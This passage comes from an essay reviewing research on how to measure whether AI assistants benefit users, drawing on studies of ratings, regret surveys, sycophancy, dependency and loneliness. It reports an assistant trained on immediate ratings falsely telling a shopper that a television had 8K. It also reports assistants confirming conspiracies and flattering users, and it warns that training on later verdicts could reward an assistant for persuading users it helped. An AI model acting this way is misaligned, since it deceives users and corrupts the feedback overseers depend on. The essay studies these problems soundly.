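The ratings come from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each type of conversation, the researchers calculated the share of ratings that were positive and compared it with the share across the whole set:

| Kind of distortion | Moderate or severe risk | Signs that it happened |
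|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

A conversation can carry a risk of harm without harming the user, so high ratings for these conversations don't show that users like what is bad for them. Sharma and colleagues compare the conversations to a visit to the doctor, who also has a lot of influence over what a patient believes and does. A nervous man who asks for the exact words to end a relationship might get good ones, use them and be right to click thumbs-up. The high ratings could partly reflect help that people were glad to have. Sharma and colleagues also allow that people may have a lasting desire to defer to others.

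The results for conversations with signs of actual harm are more revealing, though part of the pattern follows from how the researchers identified the harm. Their evidence that a value judgement or action had gone wrong often included an expression of regret, and people who regret a conversation tend to rate it badly. Signs of distorted beliefs didn't depend on regret. In the December conversations, most people who showed such signs still held the belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. A person who has just become convinced of a conspiracy will naturally be pleased with the assistant that confirmed it, as the deceived husband is pleased with his marriage. Ratings are therefore least useful for detecting harms that users don't notice.

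The researchers mention several other reasons for caution. Few users rate anything, and those who do may have had unusual conversations. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so they don't show which answer a user liked. We also don't know how the same person would have rated a more careful answer, and we would need to know that to say users prefer the risky kind. The pattern did hold across subjects, so it isn't just that people who ask about relationships rate more generously than people who ask about software.

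Sharma and colleagues partly filled this gap by testing a preference model, a program that learns to predict which answers people prefer. Developers use such models to train assistants. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to lead an assistant to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and checked which ones the preference model scored highest. Choosing the top-scoring answers made little difference to how often the assistant took over. This model had also learned to favour honest and harmless answers, so its scores didn't reflect users' approval alone. Even so, it didn't reliably score the risky answers lower.

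A thumbs-up is probably a fair guide to benefit when the user can see at once whether the help worked, as when code runs. It is a poor guide when the user wants help writing a letter to a brother, because the user rates the help before the brother has read the letter.

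## What AI users say about the help afterwards

The company behind Mira's assistant will probably never learn whether her brother forgave her. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 episodes in which people asked an assistant what to buy. In 49 of them (73%), the user wrote nothing more about the purchase after getting the advice. No user in the 67 episodes committed to buying anything.

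Polite users make transcripts even harder to interpret. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small shopping assistant learned from simulated customers, some of whom thanked it warmly for trying but left without what they wanted. In three of five runs, the software judging the conversations misclassified a few of these farewells as successes on the first night. The assistant's score in those runs fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered, while an assistant with access to the true outcomes scored 62. Researchers have to ask users afterwards to find out whether they are glad of the help.

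### Designing a follow-up survey

A survey of this kind should start from a random sample of conversations, because users who choose which ones to report will tend to pick the most memorable. Researchers may want to add extra conversations about relationships, where Sharma and colleagues found far more risk than in conversations about software, but they then have to correct for the addition. Suppose 5% of all conversations are about relationships, and users regret 20% of those and 2% of the rest. If half the sample is about relationships, 11% of the sample will report regret, but the true rate is (0.05 × 20%) + (0.95 × 2%) = 2.9%.

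On the day of the conversation, the survey should record what the user wants, what they would have done without the assistant, and how good they think the help is. Without this record, nobody can tell later whether the user has changed their mind or forgotten what they thought.

The survey also has to leave time for the help to work or fail, which in Mira's case means waiting for her brother to answer. Asking at two weeks and again at six would help show which regrets last.

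The wording matters as much as the timing. Suppose Mira's brother rang her after reading the letter, and they are now on good terms:

| Question | What it asks about | What Mira might say |
|---|---|---|
| Was the letter good? | The quality of the product | Yes |
| Did the help make you feel better? | Her feelings and what caused them | Yes, for a day or two |
| Was it worth it? | What she gained against what it cost her | Yes, it took ten minutes and he rang |
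| Would you do it again? | A future choice, given what she knows now | No, next time she could just ring him |
| Do you wish you had done something else? | The alternative she has in mind | Yes, she wishes she had written it herself |
| Do you regret it? | A painful feeling or a judgement | It depends which she takes it to mean |

Mira can give all these answers without contradicting herself. A company would count her as a satisfied customer if it asked only whether it was worth it, but as a lost one if it asked only whether she would do it again. The question about regret is the most ambiguous, so it would be better to ask separately how often the letter has bothered her and which option she would now choose for that evening.

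Existing questionnaires mix these subjects. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) asked people who had just chosen a book with an AI shopping assistant whether they had enjoyed using it and felt in control. It also asked how the assistant compared with ordinary online shopping and whether they would switch to it. Only the last two questions name an alternative. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested a browser extension that warns chatbot users about risks, checked what participants' answers referred to by asking them. A follow-up reminded them how their trust in chatbots had changed and asked whether they had been thinking of the chatbot, the extension or both.

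Finally, the survey needs a comparison group. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% came back two to three weeks later and answered the question "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" Among people who had discussed a personal problem, those who had followed the advice gave answers about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. The gap was just as large among people who had discussed hobbies, and the two groups' ratings were indistinguishable overall, so the gap alone is not good evidence that the advice helped.

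Perhaps following any advice helps people, or perhaps people who say they followed advice also tend to say it worked. The hobby group also talked to GPT-4o, so the comparison can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped. The question is also awkwardly worded, because people who had followed no advice still had to say whether the advice they followed had made them feel better.

### Rating the help once the outcome is known

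Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, used the difference between early and late ratings to train assistants. They distinguish the foresight value of an assistant's help from its hindsight value. Foresight value is how good the user expects the result to be, given what they believe when the conversation ends:

foresight value = sum of (probability the user gives each outcome × how good that outcome is)

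Hindsight value replaces the user's probabilities with those of a forecast that doesn't depend on what the assistant told the user.

To score outcomes, the researchers gave each shopper a requirement and applied a simple rule:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying an item that fails the requirement scores −1.
- Buying a suitable item scores the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid.

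In one simulated conversation, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Two sets had it, at $1,438 and $1,860, and a third, at $1,010, had no resolution specified. Buying the $1,438 set would score 1, and buying the $1,860 set would score 1,438 ÷ 1,860 = 0.77. An assistant trained on immediate ratings said that the $1,010 set also had 8K, and the customer bought it. If the customer was 95% sure of this, the foresight value was (0.95 × 1) + (0.05 × −1) = 0.90. If the set turned out not to have 8K, the purchase scored −1. The assistant had raised the foresight value by making the customer confident, without finding a suitable television.

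Training on immediate ratings rewards assistants for doing this. Liang and colleagues instead use a language model to simulate the result of the purchase, and show it to the rater before they rate the assistant. During training, another language model played the rater. On a scale from −1 to 1, one assistant trained on immediate ratings had an average rating of 0.97 and an average score of −0.71 by the rule above. The same model trained on simulated hindsight had a lower average rating, 0.41, but a higher average score, 0.18.

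The researchers then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people recruited online. Participants saw a list of products with hidden features and a requirement that their purchase had to meet. They could ask about the feature or the price, then decided whether to buy and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The researchers counted a return as regret.

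| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome was known | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score by the rule | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Users first rated the two assistants almost equally, with the worse one slightly ahead. Once they knew the outcome, they rated the better assistant more than a point higher. Even the first ratings were significantly correlated with how well people's purchases scored for the assistant trained on hindsight, but not for the other assistant. This suggests that immediate ratings are more useful when the assistant tells the truth.

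The result is convincing, but it concerns only one kind of regret. The researchers assigned the requirements and the whole session took about five minutes, so the buyers' standards stayed the same and only their beliefs about the product changed. The study therefore tests the kind of regret Mira would feel if she learned that her brother nearly threw the letter away, but not regret that comes from a change in values. It also leaves out most of what makes real follow-ups difficult, since nobody had time to forget anything and the researchers told every buyer how the purchase had turned out, whereas in ordinary life people often aren't told. The users whom Sharma and colleagues found still believing in a conspiracy would presumably praise the assistant six weeks later as well.

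Liang and colleagues also calculate how much a longer wait improves the comparison between two assistants. Suppose each day counts for a fraction γ of the day before. If a survey covers the first n days, its estimate of the difference between the assistants can be wrong by at most:

maximum error = γⁿ × (value of the best possible day − value of the worst) ÷ (1 − γ)

If the daily discount factor γ is 0.9 and a day can be worth anything from 0 to 1, the whole future is worth at most 10. The error could be as large as 4.8 if the survey covers one week, but no more than 0.12 if it covers six. These limits hold only if later days count for less. A hedonist has no reason to think a headache matters less because it comes later, and if every day counts equally, what happens after the survey can always outweigh what it covered.

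### Following people's own conversations

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied people's ordinary use of AI instead of giving them a task. Eight people, most of them students, installed a browser extension called BITE for two weeks. When they used a chatbot for one of nine purposes, such as travel, shopping or homework, the extension prompted them to rate the response. It also monitored their email for later messages on the same topic that shared enough words with the conversation. When it found one, it displayed the original exchange and prompted them to report whether it had influenced their decision and whether they would now rate it differently. A booking confirmation, for example, might trigger these questions for someone who had asked about holidays.

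BITE recorded 182 conversations, and 71 of them received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. People often changed their minds:

| Rating | Went up | Went down | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

Trust was the only rating that changed significantly. Clarity ratings fell in 29 cases and rose in none, which would be overwhelming evidence of a decline if each case were a different person. Since the change was not significant, the test probably treated each participant as a single observation. That is sensible, because one disillusioned student can lower many ratings, but it leaves a sample of eight.

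Even the result for trust is weak. If nothing had really changed and the five tests were independent, there would still be a 23% chance of at least one significant result. About 69% of the recorded conversations concerned homework, so the study also provides little evidence about letters to brothers. It shows that the method can work and gives some reason to expect trust to fall after use, but it doesn't show how often or by how much.

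The interviews are more informative about why people change their minds. One participant confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy no longer existed. Another tried a recipe and had to turn to YouTube because the instructions were confusing. But one said that the repeated surveys had made her notice how readily chatbots agree with her, so some of the fall in trust might come from being surveyed. Researchers could check by asking a random half of participants for a rating only at the follow-up.

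Comparing regret between two assistants would take far more people. If 10% of users regret the help they get from one assistant and 15% regret the help from the other, researchers would need about 680 people in each group, with one conversation each, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some follow-up studies from 2026 come closer to this size. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks, and *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) followed 470 people for two. But both studies told people what kind of help to get, and neither surveyed regret about help that people had sought for themselves. They are more useful for showing what can distort people's later judgments of help.

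### When a later verdict misleads

People who don't reply may differ from people who do. In the BITE study, trust fell in 32 of the 71 conversations with a second rating, or 45%. If it fell in none of the other 111, the true figure is 18% (32 of 182), and if it fell in all of them, it is 79% (143 of 182). This is much less of a problem in Luettgau and colleagues' trial, where only 5% were missing. About 76% of the people who returned after discussing a personal problem said they had followed the advice, so the true figure must lie between about 72% and 77%. Researchers can always publish this range and can narrow it by paying people to reply.

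*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies ask users who opt in about their regrets and progress days or weeks after a conversation. Critics could object that the answers would be biased and sparse, and that asking would threaten users' privacy. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already train assistants on stand-ins for benefit, such as engagement, whose long-term effects nobody audits. This is a good reason to collect the answers, but users who opt in may still differ from those who don't. If a company randomly assigned each user who opted in to one of two assistants, the answers could show which assistant led to less regret among them, but not how common regret is among all users.

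Memory causes errors beyond the peak-end rule. People may misremember what they expected and think they had doubts about the letter all along. Gebreegziabher and colleagues say they can't separate this hindsight bias from better judgement. Showing people the original conversation helps them remember it, but can also prompt a verdict they would not otherwise have reached. Mira might feel no regret until she is asked to reread the letter for a survey. Chi and colleagues had participants recall what they could before showing them the material again. A survey could record a verdict before and after people reread the conversation, and compare each with the rating they gave on the day.

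People also defend choices because they think they made them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers and explain their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. One person had picked an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, they praised it as specific and accurate.

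The experiment shows how easily people find reasons for a choice they believe was theirs, although the participants had no stake in the answers and Mira would surely notice if someone swapped her letter. To check for this effect, a survey could show someone two unlabelled travel plans, the one they followed and a rival, and ask which looks better. If people prefer their own plan only when it is labelled as theirs, loyalty is probably affecting their judgment. This would work for a plan they had half forgotten, but they would recognise a letter they knew by heart even without a label.

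Users may also be content because they don't know what they missed. In another of Liang and colleagues' simulated conversations, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $770 and $950, but an assistant trained on hindsight said that only the $950 one did, so the customer bought it. The scoring rule valued the purchase at only 770 ÷ 950 = 0.81. The customer would have found that the racks adjusted as promised, but wouldn't have learned from using the dishwasher that the cheaper one had them too.

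Users often can't find out how they would have done without personal help. Chi and colleagues had people reflect on the past year, then randomly assigned them either to write three goals for themselves or to receive three that an AI had written from their reflections. The AI's goals scored higher on a standard checklist of qualities such as being specific and measurable. Two weeks later, 73% of the people who had written their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 47% of the others. Someone with AI-written goals could see that they were well made, but couldn't know that she would probably have done more about her own, less polished goals. Only comparing the two groups reveals this. People given AI-written goals also felt less ownership of them, which is close to Mira's complaint, and the researchers' analysis suggests that this lower sense of ownership explains part of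 the difference in action.

Finally, an assistant can change the standard by which people judge it. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, participants discussed personal matters every other day with an assistant that either affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. A control group used no assistant. People with the affirming assistant found the conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one did. They spent as much time with other people but were slightly less satisfied with that time (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They also felt almost as well understood by the assistant as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for users of the neutral assistant.

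The researchers suggest that effortless understanding from an assistant leads people to expect more of friends and family. The difference in satisfaction is small, but it matters for anyone who asks users whether an assistant was better than talking to a friend, since users could favor the assistant because friends now seem worse. *Tailored to you* (2026) found a related pattern. After a week of seeking advice from chatbots, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot than a friend or an expert, and with some versions of the chatbot they had become less comfortable asking people.

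Researchers could detect such a shift by showing users of different assistants the same reply from an honest friend. If users of the affirming assistant rate it lower, the assistant has probably changed their standard. Researchers could also ask people beforehand what they care about, such as writing to their family in their own words, and later report how the help rates by both the old standard and the new one. These checks would show that a standard had changed, but not whether the new one was worse.

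A shifting standard is most worrying if companies train assistants on users' later verdicts, which Anderson and colleagues suggest they might do once the measures have been validated. Such training would reward an assistant for helping Mira, but also for persuading her that it had helped, because a user's verdict after six weeks can depend on everything the assistant has said in the meantime. In Liang and colleagues' method, the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by raising expectations, because that outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant told the user.

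## How AI use changes the way people feel

A user who praises an assistant after six weeks may have enjoyed its help, or may only have come to expect more of their friends. On an experience account, the benefit depends on how the user felt during those weeks, compared with how they would have felt without the assistant. Researchers have begun to test this in randomised trials, which measure momentary mood, loneliness or general well-being. Only reports of momentary mood, meaning how someone feels now, estimate experienced welfare in the strict sense. In loneliness questionnaires, people also judge whether they have enough company. In general well-being questionnaires, they look back over a period, often two weeks, or say whether they agree with statements about their lives. Answers to both therefore depend on memory and judgement as well as feeling.

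In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid American ChatGPT users to go without AI. Two other trials tested chatbots built to improve people's well-being. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) offered people a single session about a relationship that had ended. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave students an app for six weeks. The table compares these four trials with those of personal advice and of affirming assistants.

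| Trial | Groups | Momentary mood | Loneliness | General well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | AI that seeks a relationship, or AI that avoids one | Before and after each chat, for half the participants | As part of a score for social health | Yes |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Advice on a personal problem, or a chat about hobbies | Only as part of a general score | No | Yes |
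| Ibrahim and colleagues | Affirming, neutral or challenging AI, or no AI | After each chat | No, but satisfaction with social interactions | Emotional well-being |
| Zhao and colleagues | Fourteen days without AI, or one day | In daily surveys | Yes | Yes |
| Menzel and colleagues | One chatbot session, or surveys only | No | No | No, only distress about the breakup |
| Cachia and colleagues | A well-being app, or a waiting list | Mood, but only four times in six weeks | Yes | Yes |

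### Mood before and after a conversation

People often feel better after confiding in an AI. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), a diary study of emotional support from AI, most participants (22) described difficult feelings giving way to better ones during or after the conversation. But people tend to start such conversations when they feel particularly bad, and many would have felt better a few hours later anyway. One participant found it helpful just to type everything out, which might have helped without an AI too.

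Kirk and colleagues tested whether an AI's manner affects how people feel. They used a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Adding it to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, produced a chatbot that joked, talked about its supposed feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user, while subtracting it made the chatbot formal and impersonal. They randomly assigned each participant one of five strengths of the vector and either personal matters or British policy to discuss. Those who discussed personal matters reported their mood just before and just after each conversation.

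People scored 2.53 percentage points higher on the mood scale after using the relationship-seeking versions than after using the relationship-avoiding ones, adjusting for their mood beforehand. Mood after the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.12 points per session, while the fall of 0.04 points per session after the relationship-avoiding versions could easily be due to chance. If both trends were straight lines, the difference between the versions shrank from about 3.3 points in the first session to 1.8 in the twentieth.

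A hedonist would also need to know how long the lift in mood lasted, which the trial didn't measure. An extra 2.53 points for ten minutes is worth very little, but the same lift for an evening, five days a week, might be worth having. The comparison also doesn't show that either kind of AI improved people's mood more than a walk or a phone call would have.

Affirmation has a similar short-term effect. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, users of the affirming assistant felt better after their conversations than users of the neutral or challenging ones. This effect didn't grow over the twelve conversations, and the affirming assistant didn't improve emotional well-being over the three weeks any more than the others did. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the affirming one. They tended to say that it understood them best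 and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who preferred another style to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. The affirming assistant also left people slightly less satisfied with their friends and family. A company that measured only choices and mood after each chat would favour this assistant and miss that effect.

Talking about a problem can also feel worse than talking about something else. Luettgau and colleagues combined 90 questions about mood, sleep, physical symptoms, work and other matters into one general score. Just after the conversation, people who had received GPT-4o's advice on a personal problem scored 0.09 lower, relative to where they started, than people who had chatted about hobbies. This difference is small, and it had disappeared two to three weeks later. A hedonist could accept an unpleasant twenty minutes if it made the following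 weeks better, but the advice group had gained nothing over the hobby group by then, even though 75.6% of them said they had followed the advice. (So did 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot made suggestions too.)

Consistent with this result, participants judged that following personal advice helped no more than following suggestions about hobbies. The general scores had the same pattern. By the follow-up, people who had followed advice on a problem had improved by 0.11 more than those who hadn't, compared with a gap of 0.17 in the hobby group. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives are both more likely to follow advice and more likely to feel better soon. Access to a participant's personal details raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and slightly improved their later well-being, though not beyond that of the hobby group.

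The average effect could be zero if the advice helped some people and harmed others, so the researchers counted how many participants had crossed the threshold that suggests clinical depression or anxiety. The share was about 6% to 8% in every group, so there was no sign that personal advice had harmed a small number of participants.

Someone who follows advice to apply for a better job may feel no different three weeks later and still be closer to getting what they want. A desire theorist could therefore consider the advice useful.

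### Wanting the AI more while liking it less

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure someone takes in a thing, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but people with a gambling or drug addiction, for example, may keep seeking something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues looked for a milder version of this among people who talk to AI.

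The study measured liking by having participants rate the AI after each conversation. In the first session, they found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging (out of 100) than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because participants found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than they had at first and the relationship-avoiding ones more so. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

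The researchers measured wanting through what they call separation distress. At the end of each week, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". People with relationship-seeking versions scored about 6 points higher on average. Scores rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good. People are sadder about a last conversation than about a break for the weekend, so some of the rise may not reflect growing attachment.

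The researchers then fitted two straight-line trends for each participant, one through the daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was, and one through the weekly ratings of separation distress. They sorted people into four groups by whether each line went up or down:

| | Wanted the AI more over time | Wanted it less over time |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it more over time | 45.2% | 13.8% |
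| Liked it less over time | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers regard the 23% of participants who came to want the AI more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. But the classification uses only the direction of each line, so this group could include someone whose liking fell by a fraction of a point as well as someone who had come to find the AI tedious. About 68% of participants came to want the AI more and 41% came to like it less, so if wanting and liking were unrelated, we would expect 28% (0.68 × 0.41) to do both, which is more than the 23% observed. For most people, wanting and liking still moved in the same direction.

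The comparison between the randomly assigned versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who talk to relationship-seeking AI instead of relationship-avoiding AI, we would expect one more to fall into the dependency group. The number drops to 11 if the people with relationship-seeking AI also discuss personal matters and those with relationship-avoiding AI discuss politics. The sadness of the final week doesn't easily explain this difference, since everyone was about to lose their AI.

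Separation distress is still an imperfect measure of wanting, because people are also sad to lose things they simply enjoy. Whether people came back when they were free to stop would be better evidence, but these participants were paid to take part and earned bonuses for completing each week. At the end, however, they could either leave immediately or spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in a parallel study of people who had talked to the AI only once, although participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies. Some may have said goodbye only to be polite. Participants with relationship-seeking versions also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, an effect that did not appear after a single conversation.

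It is unclear what the users were missing. In this trial, people felt less understood by the AI as the weeks went on, whichever version they used. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, they felt more understood over time, especially by the affirming assistant. The trials used different models and different topics, so the decline may not be typical of AI.

For a hedonist, satisfying a want that no longer brings pleasure has no value in itself, and sadness at parting from the AI is bad for the person. On the simple desire account, each satisfied want still adds to well-being, as the addict's morning injection does. Heathwood suggests that a desire counts only if its object truly appeals to the person. This would exclude a pure craving, but it's hard to apply here because someone who finds the AI a little less engaging than they did a month ago may still find it appealing.

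### Loneliness and time with other people

In one trial, relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect after four weeks on people's emotional health or on their social health, which was scored from questions about loneliness and contact with family and friends. Everyone in the trial used some kind of AI, so the results don't show whether AI use itself makes people lonelier.

To address this, Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical purposes, and installed a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services. One group lost access for fourteen days and the other for one day. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. If scores follow a bell curve, a change of this size would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile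 for loneliness.

People without AI also saw others in person more often and felt more supported. In about 8% of their written comments, they described asking other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. But in 42% of the comments, they reported little or no change in social interactions, about as many as reported an improvement. The time they spent working did not change significantly.

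Emotional state did not change significantly, but the estimate is imprecise. Two weeks after the trial, the estimated improvement was 0.08 standard deviations. The published p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.14 either way, so the true effect could be anything from a slight worsening to an improvement of about 0.2. Participants also reported their emotional state in daily surveys, which would be the closest thing to a measure of experienced welfare, but the main paper gives daily results only for socialising and work. A hedonist therefore can't yet say that giving up AI improved these people's lives overall. They felt less lonely, but the annoyance of doing without a useful tool might have cancelled out the gain. On a desire account, more company could benefit someone who wanted it, even if their average mood stayed the same.

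People could join only if they were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, or about $173 a month. On the price curve from the national survey, roughly a quarter of AI users would have asked for more. The trial therefore excluded the people who valued AI most, and some of them might have become lonelier without it. Among participants, loneliness fell further for those who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but the time they usually spent on it each day made no difference.

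The two groups also differed in ways other than their access to AI. People who gave it up for two weeks earned an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for one day. The larger bonus might have improved their mood, but it is less likely to explain the fall in loneliness. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group dropped out, although an analysis that corrected for this gave similar results. Participants also knew which group they were in, and someone who expects a break from technology to bring them closer to other people may report that it did. OpenAI helped fund the payments to participants but had no role in the design or analysis, and the result is not favorable to its product.

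Loneliness was still 0.16 standard deviations lower two weeks after the blocking ended. People who had gone without AI for longer said they were now using it less, but use did not differ significantly among those who shared their ChatGPT records. Loneliness may have stayed lower because people kept up the habit of asking others for help.

In the student trial, by contrast, an AI app reduced loneliness. Cachia and colleagues gave half of 486 American undergraduates access to Flourish, an app whose chatbot responds to the user's mood and suggests activities. Some of these involve other people, such as complimenting someone or having a meaningful conversation. Loneliness declined in both groups over the term, but it declined faster among students with the app, who also came to feel a stronger sense of belonging on campus.

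The two results are compatible, because AI can either replace contact with other people or encourage it. Someone who gets a recipe from an assistant has one less reason to call their mother, whereas an app might suggest calling her. This difference may explain the results, but neither trial varied it alone.

### Purpose-built chatbots

The clearest benefit comes from the breakup trial. Menzel and colleagues recruited 254 British and American adults and offered about half of them a roughly 20-minute conversation with a chatbot called overit. The others only filled in surveys. The chatbot asked about the breakup, looked for a belief that was keeping the person unhappy (such as "I'm not good enough"), questioned the evidence for that belief and helped the user find another interpretation. Some users found this uncomfortable.

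Among people who completed the survey a week later, distress about the breakup had fallen by 9.2 points with the chatbot and 3.7 points without it. After about 36 days, it had fallen by 9.8 and 7.3 points, respectively. The people without the chatbot had nearly caught up, which suggests that the chatbot mainly sped up recovery.

A faster recovery is a real benefit on an experience account, even if everyone ends up in the same place. We can estimate its size as the area between the two groups' distress curves. After allowing for missing answers, the gap between the groups was about 5.4 points on day 7 and 2.9 on day 36. If it opened steadily during the first week and then narrowed steadily, the area is:

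(½ × 7 × 5.4) + (29 × 4.15) ≈ 139 point-days

That is equivalent to being 3.9 points less distressed on each of the 36 days. A researcher who measured only the final gap would underestimate the benefit, and one who measured after the gap had closed would find none.

This calculation uses the questionnaire as a measure of moment-to-moment feeling, but its questions are only about the breakup. Someone could become less upset about a former partner without feeling much better overall. A third of participants had also dropped out by day 7, and people who disliked the session may have been less likely to return. Chatbot users saw a personal "recovery score", which might have influenced their later answers. Participants had separated nearly 18 months earlier on average, so the trial provides little evidence about the first weeks after a breakup.

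This conversation was about as long as the one in Luettgau and colleagues' trial, which found no lasting benefit. The results may differ because overit followed a structured method, or because the researchers who tested it asked about the specific problem the session was meant to address. A real improvement in one relationship might barely register in a score that also covers sleep, physical symptoms and job satisfaction. The comparison groups also differed. In one trial they had a pleasant chat about hobbies, and in the other they had no conversation.

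By the sixth week, students with the Flourish app scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on positive feelings than those on the waiting list. Negative feelings, depression, anxiety and stress did not change. For a hedonist, more pleasure with the same displeasure is still a gain. Flourishing, a broad measure that includes meaning and relationships, stayed level among students with the app but declined slightly in the waiting-list group over the term. A survey of app users alone would have missed this benefit because their flourishing scores hardly changed.

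But the evidence is not strong. The researchers tested whether the groups' trends differed on eight main outcomes, and the six significant results all had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. None would remain significant after a standard correction for testing eight outcomes, though the evidence for a difference in positive feelings at week six was stronger. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third holds shares in it. The students on the waiting list got nothing new, so the benefit might come from having any new activity, or from knowing the researchers hoped for an improvement.

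### Comparing results across trials

The comparison group may explain part of the difference between these results. The trials of overit and Flourish used inactive comparison groups and found benefits. The trials that compared one AI conversation with another found little or no difference in lasting well-being, though both conversations might have helped.

The parallel study of single conversations is a rough check on Kirk and colleagues' result. People who discussed politics with the AI for a month ended with slightly better emotional health (by 0.09 standard deviations) than people who had talked to it only once. A month of personal conversations made no detectable difference. In the main trial, which did assign topics at random, people who discussed personal matters ended slightly worse off than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that confiding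 in the AI may do no direct harm but take up time that people could have spent better. A stricter test would give the comparison group another activity, such as the word games in the Replika trial.

Most of these effects are small. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects can still matter when hundreds of millions of people use AI, and a hedonist who adds up welfare across people should agree. But the effects have to be real. If uneven dropout or participants' expectations produced an error of 0.05 standard deviations, it would look as important as a real effect of that size when multiplied by a hundred million users.

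Some of the models are also old. The trials of personal advice, affirming assistants and Flourish all used versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and Llama-3.1 is from the same year. The breakup chatbot ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Better models might give more helpful advice, but they might also be harder to stop using. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they had become steadily more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model scored about 0.3 on their scale from −1 to 1. Appeal and attachment both peaked at around 0.5 and then fell, so attachment could increase if models become somewhat more relationship-seeking. The trial in which people gave up AI is the most current, because its participants lost access to the assistants they were using in mid-2026.

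None of the trials followed people for more than about six weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with the chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person and reported lower well-being. The associations were weak. The study was not a trial, and it measured time with other people only in the second survey, so we can't tell whether chatbots had replaced company or people with little company had turned to chatbots. Most of the 63% who did not return had stopped using the recruitment site, which may have had nothing to do with how they felt. But people with lower well-being at the start were more likely to return, and those who had used the chatbots most intensively were less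 likely to, so we know least about the heaviest users.

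## Choosing and combining measures of benefit to AI users

A company with two versions of an assistant usually has to decide which to release long before anyone knows how its users' lives have gone. It can find out which version people choose, how they rate the answers, whether they are glad of the help later and how they feel from day to day. These measures compare as follows:

| | Choice | Immediate rating | Later endorsement | Momentary feeling |
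|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which theory makes it direct evidence? | A desire account that counts preferences between whole options | None, though it shows whether the user liked the answer | Theories on which a person's informed judgement of their life counts, such as Sumner's | The experience account |
| What does it miss? | Options people don't know about, and later changes of mind | Whether the help worked | Losses people never discover, and the views of people who don't reply | Benefits nobody feels, and moments between prompts |
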